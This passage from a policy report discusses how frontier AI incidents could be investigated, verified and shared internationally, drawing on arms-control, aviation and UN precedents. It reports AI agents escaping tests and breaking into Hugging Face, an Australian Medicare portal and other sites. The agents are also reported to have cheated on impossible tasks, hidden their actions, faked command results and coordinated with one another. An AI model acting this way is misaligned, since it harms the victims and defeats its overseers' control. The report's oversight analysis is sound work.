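| Step | Access needed | Who can refuse now |
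|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | An order to everyone who holds records | The developer, the user of the system, outside testers and cloud hosts |
| Establish which model and version acted | Version records and a way to check them | The developer |
| Interview staff | Employees' time, and their freedom to speak | The developer and each employee |
| Reproduce the behaviour | The same model, settings and tools on isolated computers | The developer |
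| Find the causes | Training records, change logs and internal decisions | The developer |
| Issue recommendations | The right to publish, and to receive a reply | The developer can ignore them |

**Preserving the logs** comes first because some evidence disappears within seconds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it is lost. The contents of a chip's memory disappear first, followed by the text the model was processing and its traffic with other computers. Ordinary logs last as long as the company keeps them. Weights and training data last longest and often explain the most, but the victim of an incident can rarely access them.

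How long a company keeps its logs can determine whether an investigation is possible. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its rules, according to Ezell and colleagues. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. A company with a 30-day policy would have deleted the logs more than three weeks before then. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the company extends if someone needs to investigate, and longer storage for agents doing riskier work.

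The developer may not hold all the records. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running, so the laboratory presumably had some of the best evidence. An international body would need the power to send preservation notices to testers and cloud hosts as well as the developer. This is a mild power, since recipients would have to keep their files but would not have to show them to anyone.

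**Establishing which model acted** is hard because a product name can cover several versions, and a developer can replace one with another without saying so. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped record that ties a particular action to the exact model, settings and stored data behind it. Without one, an outside investigator may spend weeks testing the wrong model. According to Axios, two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the work. Testing only the public model would have missed the one most involved.

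**Interviews** provide information missing from logs, such as who approved a test and what they knew about earlier escapes. Employees may be bound by secrecy agreements or afraid of losing their jobs, and an international body could not compel anyone to answer. It would have to rely on a national authority with that power.

**Reproducing the behaviour** lets investigators test an explanation. They need the same version of the model with the same tools, on computers it cannot escape from. Models don't respond identically every time, so a single attempt proves little. If an agent breaks out in one run out of 100, investigators need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. They can then change one condition at a time. For example, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had received impossible tasks by mistake, so an investigator could give the same model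 only solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for a way to cheat.

**Incidents usually have several causes.** Ezell and colleagues sort them into the agent's training and design, the circumstances it worked in, and errors in what it noticed, understood, decided or did. At OpenAI, the training may have played a part, the impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and shared software let them find one another. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds the question of whether a model caused harm by mistake or intentionally. The model's written reasoning helps to answer this, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

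Someone needs to follow up on recommendations. In aviation, a state that receives a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days, saying what action it is taking or why it is taking none. An AI body could ask for the same without any power over the company, and could publish the replies.

### What OpenAI's voluntary inquiries left out

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach itself and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR and Redwood conducted an outside inquiry and produced a 91-page report, compared with OpenAI's 37 pages, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not check OpenAI's report, because they did not see it before it was published and their agreement did not include confirming its claims.

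METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and answered seven agreed questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. Besides OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, the agreement left out:

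- whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- how far the agents had compromised the computers they entered.

Within those limits, the researchers had substantial access. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They said the selection was incomplete, and on a later visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the records were complete, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had records of the vast majority of the relevant activity.

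They could not reproduce the attack because they had no access to the research model that led it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but no one can test the explanations for what it did without running it under controlled conditions.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. To its credit, METR discloses in a footnote that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though the researchers stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's invitation faces the same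 pressure.

Readers of the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong were blunter. One argued that nobody should call the report independent while OpenAI controlled the redactions and future access, and asked for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have. Denying the report's independence goes a little too far, because the researchers did press for missing data and published findings that embarrassed the company. But OpenAI decided which questions they could answer, and that control matters more for an outside inquiry than the redactions do.

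Another objection was that the researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They had little choice, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. One of the model's analyses did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. An international body should use models from a different developer, and would need a budget for them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free, to study roughly one week of agent activity.

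### Why the law does not secure an independent inquiry

In the United States, a report to a state government need not lead to any investigation. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents, but their laws don't specify what inquiry follows or what evidence the company must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which might reveal that a company keeps poor logs, but an auditor could not reconstruct an incident if the company no longer had the logs.

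US federal policy on AI incidents is still being developed. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The same month, three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents.

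The EU has more power. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and request access to a model to evaluate it, using outside experts if it wishes. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal probes could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

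These powers have two gaps. The AI Office may investigate but does not have to, as GovAI pointed out. Lawyers can also dispute whether the Act covers a research model that a company never put on the market, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that lawmakers require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends that they specify what data developers must preserve, make agents easier to trace to whoever runs them, and require plans for fixing failures, with checks that companies carry out the plans and share the lessons. To encourage early and candid reports, it recommends that governments try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect a company from some of the consequences of what it discloses.

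The rule on preserving data should come first. It costs companies relatively little, and the other powers are of little use to an investigator once the logs are gone. Mandatory investigation and safe harbours need to be introduced together, because a company that expects an investigation whenever it reports has a new reason not to report.

### What weapons inspectors can demand

Arms control treaties give international inspectors much stronger rights on paper. Governments have seldom used the strongest of them.

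The IAEA's best-known request for a special inspection was to North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples indicated several operations over a longer period, so there might have been more plutonium than the government had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste that could have settled the question.

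The IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but never allowed the special inspection.

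Still, the IAEA's routine measurements had exposed a false declaration, and other governments learned from North Korea's refusal that it had something to hide. But the IAEA's right to inspect was effective only if the Security Council was willing to back it. The United States and China, the main states developing AI, can both veto the Council's resolutions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was meant to make inspections harder to refuse. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but under an arrangement called *managed access* it can cover equipment, put away papers and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter.

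No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, invites a similar request in return, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Members have preferred to send each other questions under the Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. The power to request an inspection may still deter cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

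The timetable for challenge inspections would be too slow for AI. The inspected state can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Traces of a nerve agent often survive that long, but someone can delete a log in seconds. A challenge inspection of an AI company would need a preservation notice in force before the inspectors set out.

American law also weakens the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1998 act that implements the treaty requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner does not consent, and it lets the president deny an inspection that might threaten national security. Congress would probably want the same exception for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

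Any UN member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, under a 1987 General Assembly resolution that the Security Council endorsed in 1988. He has no permanent inspectors for this. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and he assembles a team when he needs one.

In March 2013 Syria asked the UN to investigate an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. Syria objected when other governments wanted the team to examine further allegations, and the experts did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a few miles from the experts' hotel. Syria agreed to let the experts into Ghouta, and they began work there on 26 August. They interviewed survivors, took blood, urine and soil samples, and measured the rockets. On 16 September they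 reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin.

The team therefore took five months to get into the country and less than a month to establish what had happened. It never reached Khan al-Assal. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired the rockets, and governments gave that question to later bodies.

An AI version could start with a list of experts whom governments nominate in advance, and would need no permanent inspectorate. Governments would agree to it more easily if it did not assign blame. But investigators would still have to identify the AI system involved, because Australia would have learned nothing new from a finding that "an AI agent" had entered the Medicare portal.

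### Checking a model without taking its weights

Researchers are working on ways to check claims about an AI model without revealing its weights, which would be a technical counterpart to managed access.

The simplest check uses a digital fingerprint, or *hash*, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one weight in a model's file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. A developer could register a fingerprint with an international body whenever it started using a new version. After an incident, investigators could check that the model the developer handed over was the one it had registered. They would still have to show that this model had caused the incident.

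A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further by letting a developer prove that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given output, without revealing the weights. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that could compute such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Frontier models are much larger and agents' transcripts are very long, so the method is better suited to checking a few disputed steps than a whole log.

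Investigators could also rerun logged steps on a sealed computer that both sides trust. It would load the weights, check their fingerprint, feed in the recorded inputs and report only whether the recorded outputs were plausible. The test has to allow some margin because small numerical differences between chips prevent an exact match.

A sample would often be enough. Suppose a company hands over 1,300 transcripts after rewriting 13 of them, and investigators check 300 at random. Each altered transcript has a 1,000 in 1,300 chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all 13 escape is about:

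(1,000 ÷ 1,300)¹³ ≈ 3%

The investigators would have a 97% chance of picking at least one altered transcript, but a 23% chance if the company had altered only one.

None of these methods would detect a transcript the company withheld, which is why METR's check against the message board was useful. They also cannot establish what happened outside the model. At least 96 of the transcripts METR reviewed contained faked results, where an agent appeared to run one command while another ran in its place. Rerunning the model would confirm that it had written the recorded words but would not reveal that the result was faked. Investigators need logs from a computer the agent did not control, such as the victim's, to detect this.

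### A scale of powers

The precedents suggest four levels of power, from the easiest for governments to accept to the hardest.

| Power | What it can establish | Legal basis | How it could discourage reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, with a deadline | Whether the accounts of the company, its government and the victim agree | A mandate from member states, and a treaty if replies are compulsory | Slightly, if only those who report get questions |
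| Inquiry by consent | What happened, within the agreed scope | An agreement with the company, and usually its government | Little, because the company sets the terms |
| Observers in a national inquiry | Whether investigators saw the main evidence and followed it | A treaty right, and a national law that requires an inquiry | Moderately, if a company fears that foreign officials will learn its secrets |
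| Inspection on demand | Whether the report is true and complete | A treaty, and national laws that let inspectors into private premises | Strongly, if a report can lead to a search |

A body can use questions to help check a report by comparing the answers of different companies. If it had asked OpenAI and Hugging Face for the same dates and account names in July 2026, any conflict between their answers would have shown it where to investigate. However, companies can give consistent answers that leave out the same information.

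For serious incidents, the best aim is for the international body to have observers with rights like those in aviation investigations. National investigators would compel the company to cooperate under a law their own courts can enforce, so the company could not choose what the investigation covers. This arrangement fails if the state where the developer is based opens no inquiry, as would have been likely in California after the Hugging Face breach. The treaty therefore has to require an inquiry for incidents above a set level of severity.

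Inspection on demand is the only power that would let outsiders verify a report when both the company and its government object. It is also the most open to abuse, since a government could request an inspection of a foreign developer to steal its methods. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection proceeds unless members vote to stop it, which would be too permissive for AI. Requiring a majority vote in favour would be safer, and the inspectors could work through sealed computers where possible.

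An ordinary report should not trigger an inspection. If inspectors came only when accounts conflicted, a developer missed a deadline or someone else revealed the incident first, developers could lower their risk of inspection by reporting promptly and answering questions.

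## Who should be allowed to see the reports?

Different readers should see different parts of the same report. A government whose computers are under attack needs technical details within hours, and the public needs to know what happened and whose system caused it, but hardly anyone needs instructions for repeating the attack. The receiving body should set access separately for each field of a report. It should also put an end date on most restrictions, because some secrets stop being dangerous within weeks.

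### Secrets that expire and secrets that don't

A candid report on a frontier AI incident could contain at least six kinds of information that somebody has good reason to protect.

| Information | Example | What could go wrong | When the reason for secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaws | The commands an agent used to enter a server | Others copy the attack | Once the owners of exposed systems have installed a fix |
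| Dangerous capabilities | Text in which a model explains how to make a pathogen | Someone follows the instructions | Possibly never |
| Trade secrets | How the developer trained the agent | Rivals copy the method | Gradually, as the method becomes known or outdated |
| Personal data | A user's prompts or a patient's records | Fraud, embarrassment or worse | Not in the person's lifetime |
| Intelligence sources | An intercepted message between attackers | The source goes silent or comes to harm | Often after decades |
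| Evidence for lawsuits | An engineer's account of who approved a test | Witnesses adjust their stories, or stop talking | When the cases are over |

A flaw in one organisation's server is dangerous only until it is repaired. A flaw in a program that thousands of organisations use stays dangerous until most of them have updated. Tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards can last even longer, since the same trick may work on other companies' models and on downloaded copies that nobody can update.

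Logs of user data may still be unsafe to share after companies replace names with codes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that these logs raise privacy concerns because attackers can sometimes work out who the people are.

### Five tiers

A workable scheme could have five confidentiality tiers. The delays in the table are judgements, though some have precedents. For example, many security researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

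| Tier | Contents | Delay | Who decides | Ground for appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat only | Working attack instructions, dangerous model outputs, training methods, staff statements | Until the reason for secrecy ends, with a review every year | Head of the incident office | A state needs the information to protect itself |
| Affected states | What the system did on their territory, the relevant logs, how to stop it | None, with a target of 24 hours | Duty officer | None beforehand; a company or state can complain afterwards |
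| All members | Type of system, outline of the method, protective steps | 7 days, or up to 90 for details of an open flaw | Head of the incident office | The notice would help attackers more than defenders |
| Vetted researchers | Standard data fields and redacted transcripts, on the body's own computers | 6 months | Access committee with outside members | The redaction missed something, or the committee refused access without good reason |
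| Public | Date, developer, type of system, countries, harm, and severity if known | 30 days for basic facts, 12 months for a fuller account | Head of the incident office, with publication as the default | Publication would do specific damage that a short delay would prevent |

Appeals would go to three people from a standing list, none of them connected with the company or state involved.

Affected states come before other members because every extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of leaking a notice, or of letting its own spies use it. If the body tells 3 governments, the chance that at least one does so is about 3%. If it tells 150, the chance is:

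1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

The body should assume that anything it sends to all members will reach attackers before long.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports about AI agents, also recommends setting the level of detail by use, with different versions for publication, for reproducing the incident and for a court case. It recommends fixed categories over narrative text, with each category broad enough to contain many reports, so that readers can't identify a particular company or person. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a public notice about "an agent that escaped during a cybersecurity exam" would point to OpenAI even without naming it. Broad categories can still hide the identity of an individual engineer or user, and the scheme should concentrate on protecting those people.

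### One invented report

Suppose a developer in Country A is testing an AI agent. On 3 March the agent escapes and enters a hospital's booking system in Country B, where it reads the appointment records of 40 patients. It gets in through a previously unknown flaw in the upload feature of a program that 1,000 hospitals worldwide use. The developer reports the incident on 5 March, and the program's maker releases a fix on 26 March.

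| Field | First readers | Later readers |
|---|---|---|
| Date, country, type of system, number of patients | Country B, 5 March | All members, 12 March; the public, 4 April |
| Developer's name | Country B, 5 March | All members, 12 March; the public, 4 April |
| Hospital's name | Country B, 5 March | Nobody else, unless the hospital agrees |
| The existence of a flaw in the upload feature | Country B and the program's maker, 5 March | All members, 26 March, with the fix |
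| The agent's exact commands | Secretariat and the program's maker, 5 March | Researchers, 5 September, if most hospitals have updated |
| The agent's transcript | Country B, for the part about the hospital | Researchers, 5 September, after redaction |
| A suspected fault in the training | Secretariat | All members get the general lesson without the method |
| An engineer's statement on who approved the test | Secretariat | The public gets the finding within 12 months, but not the statement |
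| The 40 patients' records | Nobody; they stay at the hospital | Nobody |

The body must be able to send the commands to the program's maker at once, because only the maker can fix the flaw, even though it is not a state and does not fit any tier. The hospital should tell the patients itself, as many countries' privacy laws already require, so that they don't have to wait for the public notice in April.

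Even if the public report omits the engineer's statement, the facts should still be available in court. A patient who sues could demand the developer's emails about the test.

### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear safety already separates public severity ratings from restricted technical reports. The five tiers would keep that separation but add a deadline for sharing the basic facts, even if the incident has not yet been rated.

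The rules on chemical weapons are a harder test, because they protect the kind of industrial secrets that AI developers worry about. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its confidentiality policy, as set out in OPCW (2017), has three classes: restricted, protected and highly protected. The class depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much it could advantage a particular person, company or state. Whatever the class, who may read a document depends on who needs it. Even a highly protected document can go to every member if the Convention requires it.

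Several of these rules would suit AI. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need. Staff store data, as far as they can, in a form that does not identify the plant, and sensitive plans can stay locked up at the plant. An AI developer could keep a model's most dangerous outputs on its own premises. The international body would hold only a digital fingerprint of the files, so it could later show that nobody had changed them.

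The OPCW lets the state that supplies information choose its classification, which would not work for AI incidents. The restriction lasts indefinitely unless that state sets an end date, and the OPCW needs the state's written consent to lower the classification. States must not use secrecy to conceal a violation of the Convention, but an embarrassing AI incident might not violate any treaty, so that exception would seldom help. Under the OPCW's rule, a developer state could permanently keep the details of a breach like the one at Medicare from most other members.

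An AI body should let whoever reports an incident propose an access tier for each field of the report, but its own staff should make the decision. Restrictions should lapse unless someone gives a reason to renew them. Some governments would send less information as a result, but a body that could never release anything without permission would be of little use to the other members.

### Leaks and break-ins

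A body that collected reports of unfixed flaws from every frontier developer would be a very attractive target for spies, and international organisations have a poor record of keeping intruders out.

Hackers entered UN networks in Geneva and Vienna in July 2019. An internal report listed 42 compromised servers and 25 suspicious ones, according to Inquirer Technology's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack* (2020). The hackers had cleared the logs that would have shown what they took. The UN detected the intrusion in August, but the head of its staff council said employees heard only about "infrastructure maintenance work". The public found out in January 2020, after someone leaked the internal report to journalists. A UN spokesman said the organisation had kept quiet because it could not determine the incident's nature and scope, according to Scripps News' *U.N. Offices Targeted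 In 'Sophisticated' Cyberattack*. This is a poor reason for silence, since the first notice of a breach is nearly always incomplete.

Three of the compromised servers belonged to the UN human rights office, which depends on people who take risks to report abuses. The office said the hackers had obtained nothing confidential and issued a statement to reassure those people. An AI body would likewise worry after a break-in that companies and whistleblowers might stop reporting to it.

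*Una brecha de seguridad en la ONU expone los datos* (Llopart, 2026) reports that an intruder got into the app that people in Gaza use to register for aid from the World Food Programme, a UN agency, and exposed recipients' data. Such a loss is permanent because the agency can't give recipients new identities the way it can reset a password. For this reason, the hospital in the invented case should never send its patients' records to the body.

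The OPCW has faced threats from outside and from its own staff. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network from the car park of a hotel next door.

The insider case concerned Douma, a Syrian town where the OPCW was investigating an alleged chemical attack. An inspector wrote an unauthorised engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there. He gave outside professors a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but it held highly protected files, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. Investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had sent it. The OPCW responded with more training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its rules.

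Inspectors also disagreed about what had happened at Douma. In a document published by the United Nations (2020), a former inspector said that by July 2018 the team seriously doubted that a chemical attack had taken place. The OPCW replied that the two inspectors it accused of breaches had not seen most of the evidence, which its staff analysed later. In 2023 it concluded that Syria's air force had dropped the cylinders. Outsiders had trouble judging the dispute in 2019 because much of the evidence was secret, and this secrecy probably gave the leaked assessment more influence than it deserved. If vetted outside engineers could have checked the full file, the OPCW could have answered its critics much more convincingly.

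An AI body could not prevent every leak, but it could limit the damage. It could delete attack instructions once most users had installed the fix, keep the top tier on computers with no internet connection, and record everyone who opened a file. It should also report its own breaches to the companies and states concerned within five days, the same deadline this report proposes for developers. Those companies would have little other protection. The OPCW, for example, accepts no liability when its staff leak a secret.

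### Does secrecy produce more reports?

The case for secrecy is that people report more when reporting does not hurt them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that companies afraid of exposing their intellectual property may under-report, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. Both ideas are plausible, but neither paper measures the effect on reporting.

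The best-known figures come from Danish air traffic control. Until 2001 controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and exposure in the press, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then made reporting compulsory and confidential, with immunity from most penalties. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year.

Such a large jump is unlikely to be a coincidence, but Denmark changed several rules at once, so nobody can tell how much of it confidentiality caused. Controllers report as individuals who fear for their jobs, whereas an AI company has to consider lawsuits, customers and its share price. Confidentiality is clearly not enough by itself, since most members of the IAEA's confidential trafficking database filed no reports in 2025.

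European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects people who make honest mistakes, and requires officials to remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites it as proof that a duty to report can coexist with fair treatment of the person who reports. The law is a good model for protecting an AI company's staff, but not for keeping the company anonymous.

The case for publishing reports is that outsiders can check them. Ezell and colleagues point out that when reports stay inside a developer, nobody else can analyse them or hold the company to account. In the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI told the Australian agency in a private email that its agent had created a small test file on the server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said publicly that the agent had written files, but OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, according to Novaknown's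 *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Until journalists obtained the email, readers could not know that OpenAI had already admitted it.

Publicity also puts pressure on companies. Within a week of Albanese's public criticism, OpenAI admitted that it had bungled its response (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Sam Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites*). The incidents in that story involved two US government departments and the financial markets regulator, and took place without OpenAI's knowledge. A public description of how agents behave might help website owners recognise such incidents even when the developer has missed them.

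People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Publishing reports would help fill gaps in the public databases, which tend to miss slow or scattered harm, especially where someone has a reason not to disclose it, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

Companies and outsiders mostly care about different fields in a report. Companies have the strongest case for keeping attack methods, training and staff statements secret, while outsiders mainly need to know that the incident happened, whose system was involved and what harm it did. They conflict mainly over the developer's name. To encourage reporting, the body could give a company that reports on time the full 30 days before publication, and name a company that hid an incident as soon as the body's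 staff have confirmed it.

Reports of near misses inside a developer's own network deserve more protection. Nobody outside the developer needs to act on them, and their value depends mostly on candour, so the body could publish only totals for all developers combined.

### When a state objects to a warning

Governments may have good reasons to keep an incident from the public for a time. In September 2026, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, according to tabled documents reported by Information Age. Albanese also complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell Australia, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). The two positions are consistent, because a government needs to hear about a breach early and may then need a few days to secure its systems before the public hears.

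The decision is harder when withholding a warning leaves other countries exposed. Suppose that in the hospital example, Country C's intelligence service tells the body in confidence on 10 March that criminals are using the same flaw. Country C objects to any warning because the criminals might realise that someone is reading their messages. The fix is still 16 days away. A warning would let some hospitals switch off the upload feature, but it would also alert more attackers to the flaw.

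| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that switch off the feature | 0 | 500 |
| Hospitals still exposed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chance of a break-in at each before the fix | 10% | 15% |
| Expected break-ins | 100 | 75 |

On these invented figures, the body should send the warning. But if only 200 hospitals acted on it, the expected number of break-ins would be 120, and the warning would do more harm than good. The body therefore needs to reach people who can switch the feature off, which may mean phone calls from each country's focal point instead of a notice on a website.

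On 5 March, it was better not to warn the hospitals. Only the developer's agent was known to have used the flaw, so without a warning each hospital's chance of a break-in might have been 1%, which would mean 10 break-ins. If a warning had raised the risk by the same five percentage points, to 6%, there would have been 30 break-ins among the 500 hospitals still exposed.

The body should have a duty to warn when it has credible evidence of continuing or imminent serious harm, the recipients can act on the warning, and the warning is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. An objecting state would get a hearing but no veto, as under the WHO's rules on outbreaks. It would have up to 24 hours to propose different wording, or less in an emergency. The warning can be very short. Hospitals need to know which feature to switch off, but not that Country C intercepted a message or that criminals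 are involved.

If even a short warning would reveal the source and could get someone killed, the head of the incident office should be able to hold the warning for a few days while Country C protects the person. The office should record its reasons for sending or holding the warning, and an appeals panel should review them afterwards. The body should also publish a yearly count of objections and overruled objections. This would fit the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's call for "resolute transparency" in the institutions that govern AI.

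If the body had the right to overrule objections, it would receive less information, because intelligence services usually insist on controlling what happens to their tips. It could reduce this loss by agreeing terms in advance that let a service mark a tip as one the body may act on but not mention. A service that found even this too risky would probably withhold the tip, and the hospitals would then depend on the service to warn them directly.

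## Is the United Nations a poor place for frontier AI incident reports?

The UN is a poor place to send the full details of a frontier AI incident, but a reasonable one for circulating short warnings and general lessons. The usual objections to UN involvement are strong for investigation and verification but much weaker for notification. Most of them would also apply to a new agency outside the UN.

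### Two countries build nearly all of it

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Companies in those two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An organisation with 193 members therefore looks too large for incident reporting, since two governments have authority over nearly all the developers and the other 191 have little evidence to contribute. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument about AI governance that also applies to incident reports. They expect like-minded allies to cooperate most deeply on AI and wider groups to find less common ground, and they see little room for deep cooperation between the United States and China at the UN.

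In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a two-country channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the key sentence from each government's brief announcement, and neither sentence gives a trigger, a deadline or an operator. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

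A two-country channel would often leave out the country where the harm happens. In 2026 OpenAI's agents entered an Australian health portal, took over a German wiki and targeted the website of a UN agency in Geneva. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have included any of the victims. The Panel adds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they cannot inspect. These countries are unlikely to learn what an agent did unless someone tells them.

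The concentration of frontier AI development in a few states makes notification easier, because a body that gets good reports from those states can warn all the others. The nuclear notification treaty works similarly, since most of its member states have no working nuclear power plant. But concentration is a serious obstacle to investigation and verification, because neither a UN office nor an IAEA-style agency could get a developer's logs if the developer's state refused to help.

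### Every extra member is another possible leak

A frontier incident report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and UN membership includes governments that would like to exploit it. Anything sent to all 193 members would probably leak soon. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council on 23 September 2026 for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* summarises a 2024 workshop that the UN's Advisory Body co-hosted, whose participants included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. It warns that commercial sensitivities are likely to discourage sharing and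 suggests collating the information anonymously.

But a warning can leave out most of the secret details. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the flaw in one sentence and offered supporting evidence separately. According to Information Age, staff began work the day they read it and confirmed the vulnerability four days later with help from penetration testers, who look for flaws by trying to break in. Other health ministries would have needed even less detail, because they only had to check whether their own public pages had a similar weakness.

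Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He fears an "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies and everyone else. Defenders would certainly learn from the traces, but a full trace of the Medicare breach would probably include the commands that worked. His argument therefore better supports sharing traces with vetted experts, or publishing them after a fix, than sending them immediately to 193 governments.

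### UN procedure is slow

The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* says the UN designed many of its deliberative processes "in an era of telegrams". *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) calls the wait until 2026 for the first Global Dialogue "an eternity in AI timelines".

The UN's experience with cyber incidents supports them. Its directory of national contact points lets governments communicate securely and directly about such incidents, including attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The dates below come from Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026), a chapter in a UNIDIR history of the negotiations.

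| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | A UN expert group first mentions national contact points |
| July 2015 | A later expert group proposes a directory |
| August 2022 | Governments agree to create it |
| May 2024 | The directory opens, with contacts from 92 states |
| June 2024 | The UN sends the first test message |
| March 2025 | Contacts take part in the first simulation exercise |
| July 2025 | Governments call for regular tests and exercises |

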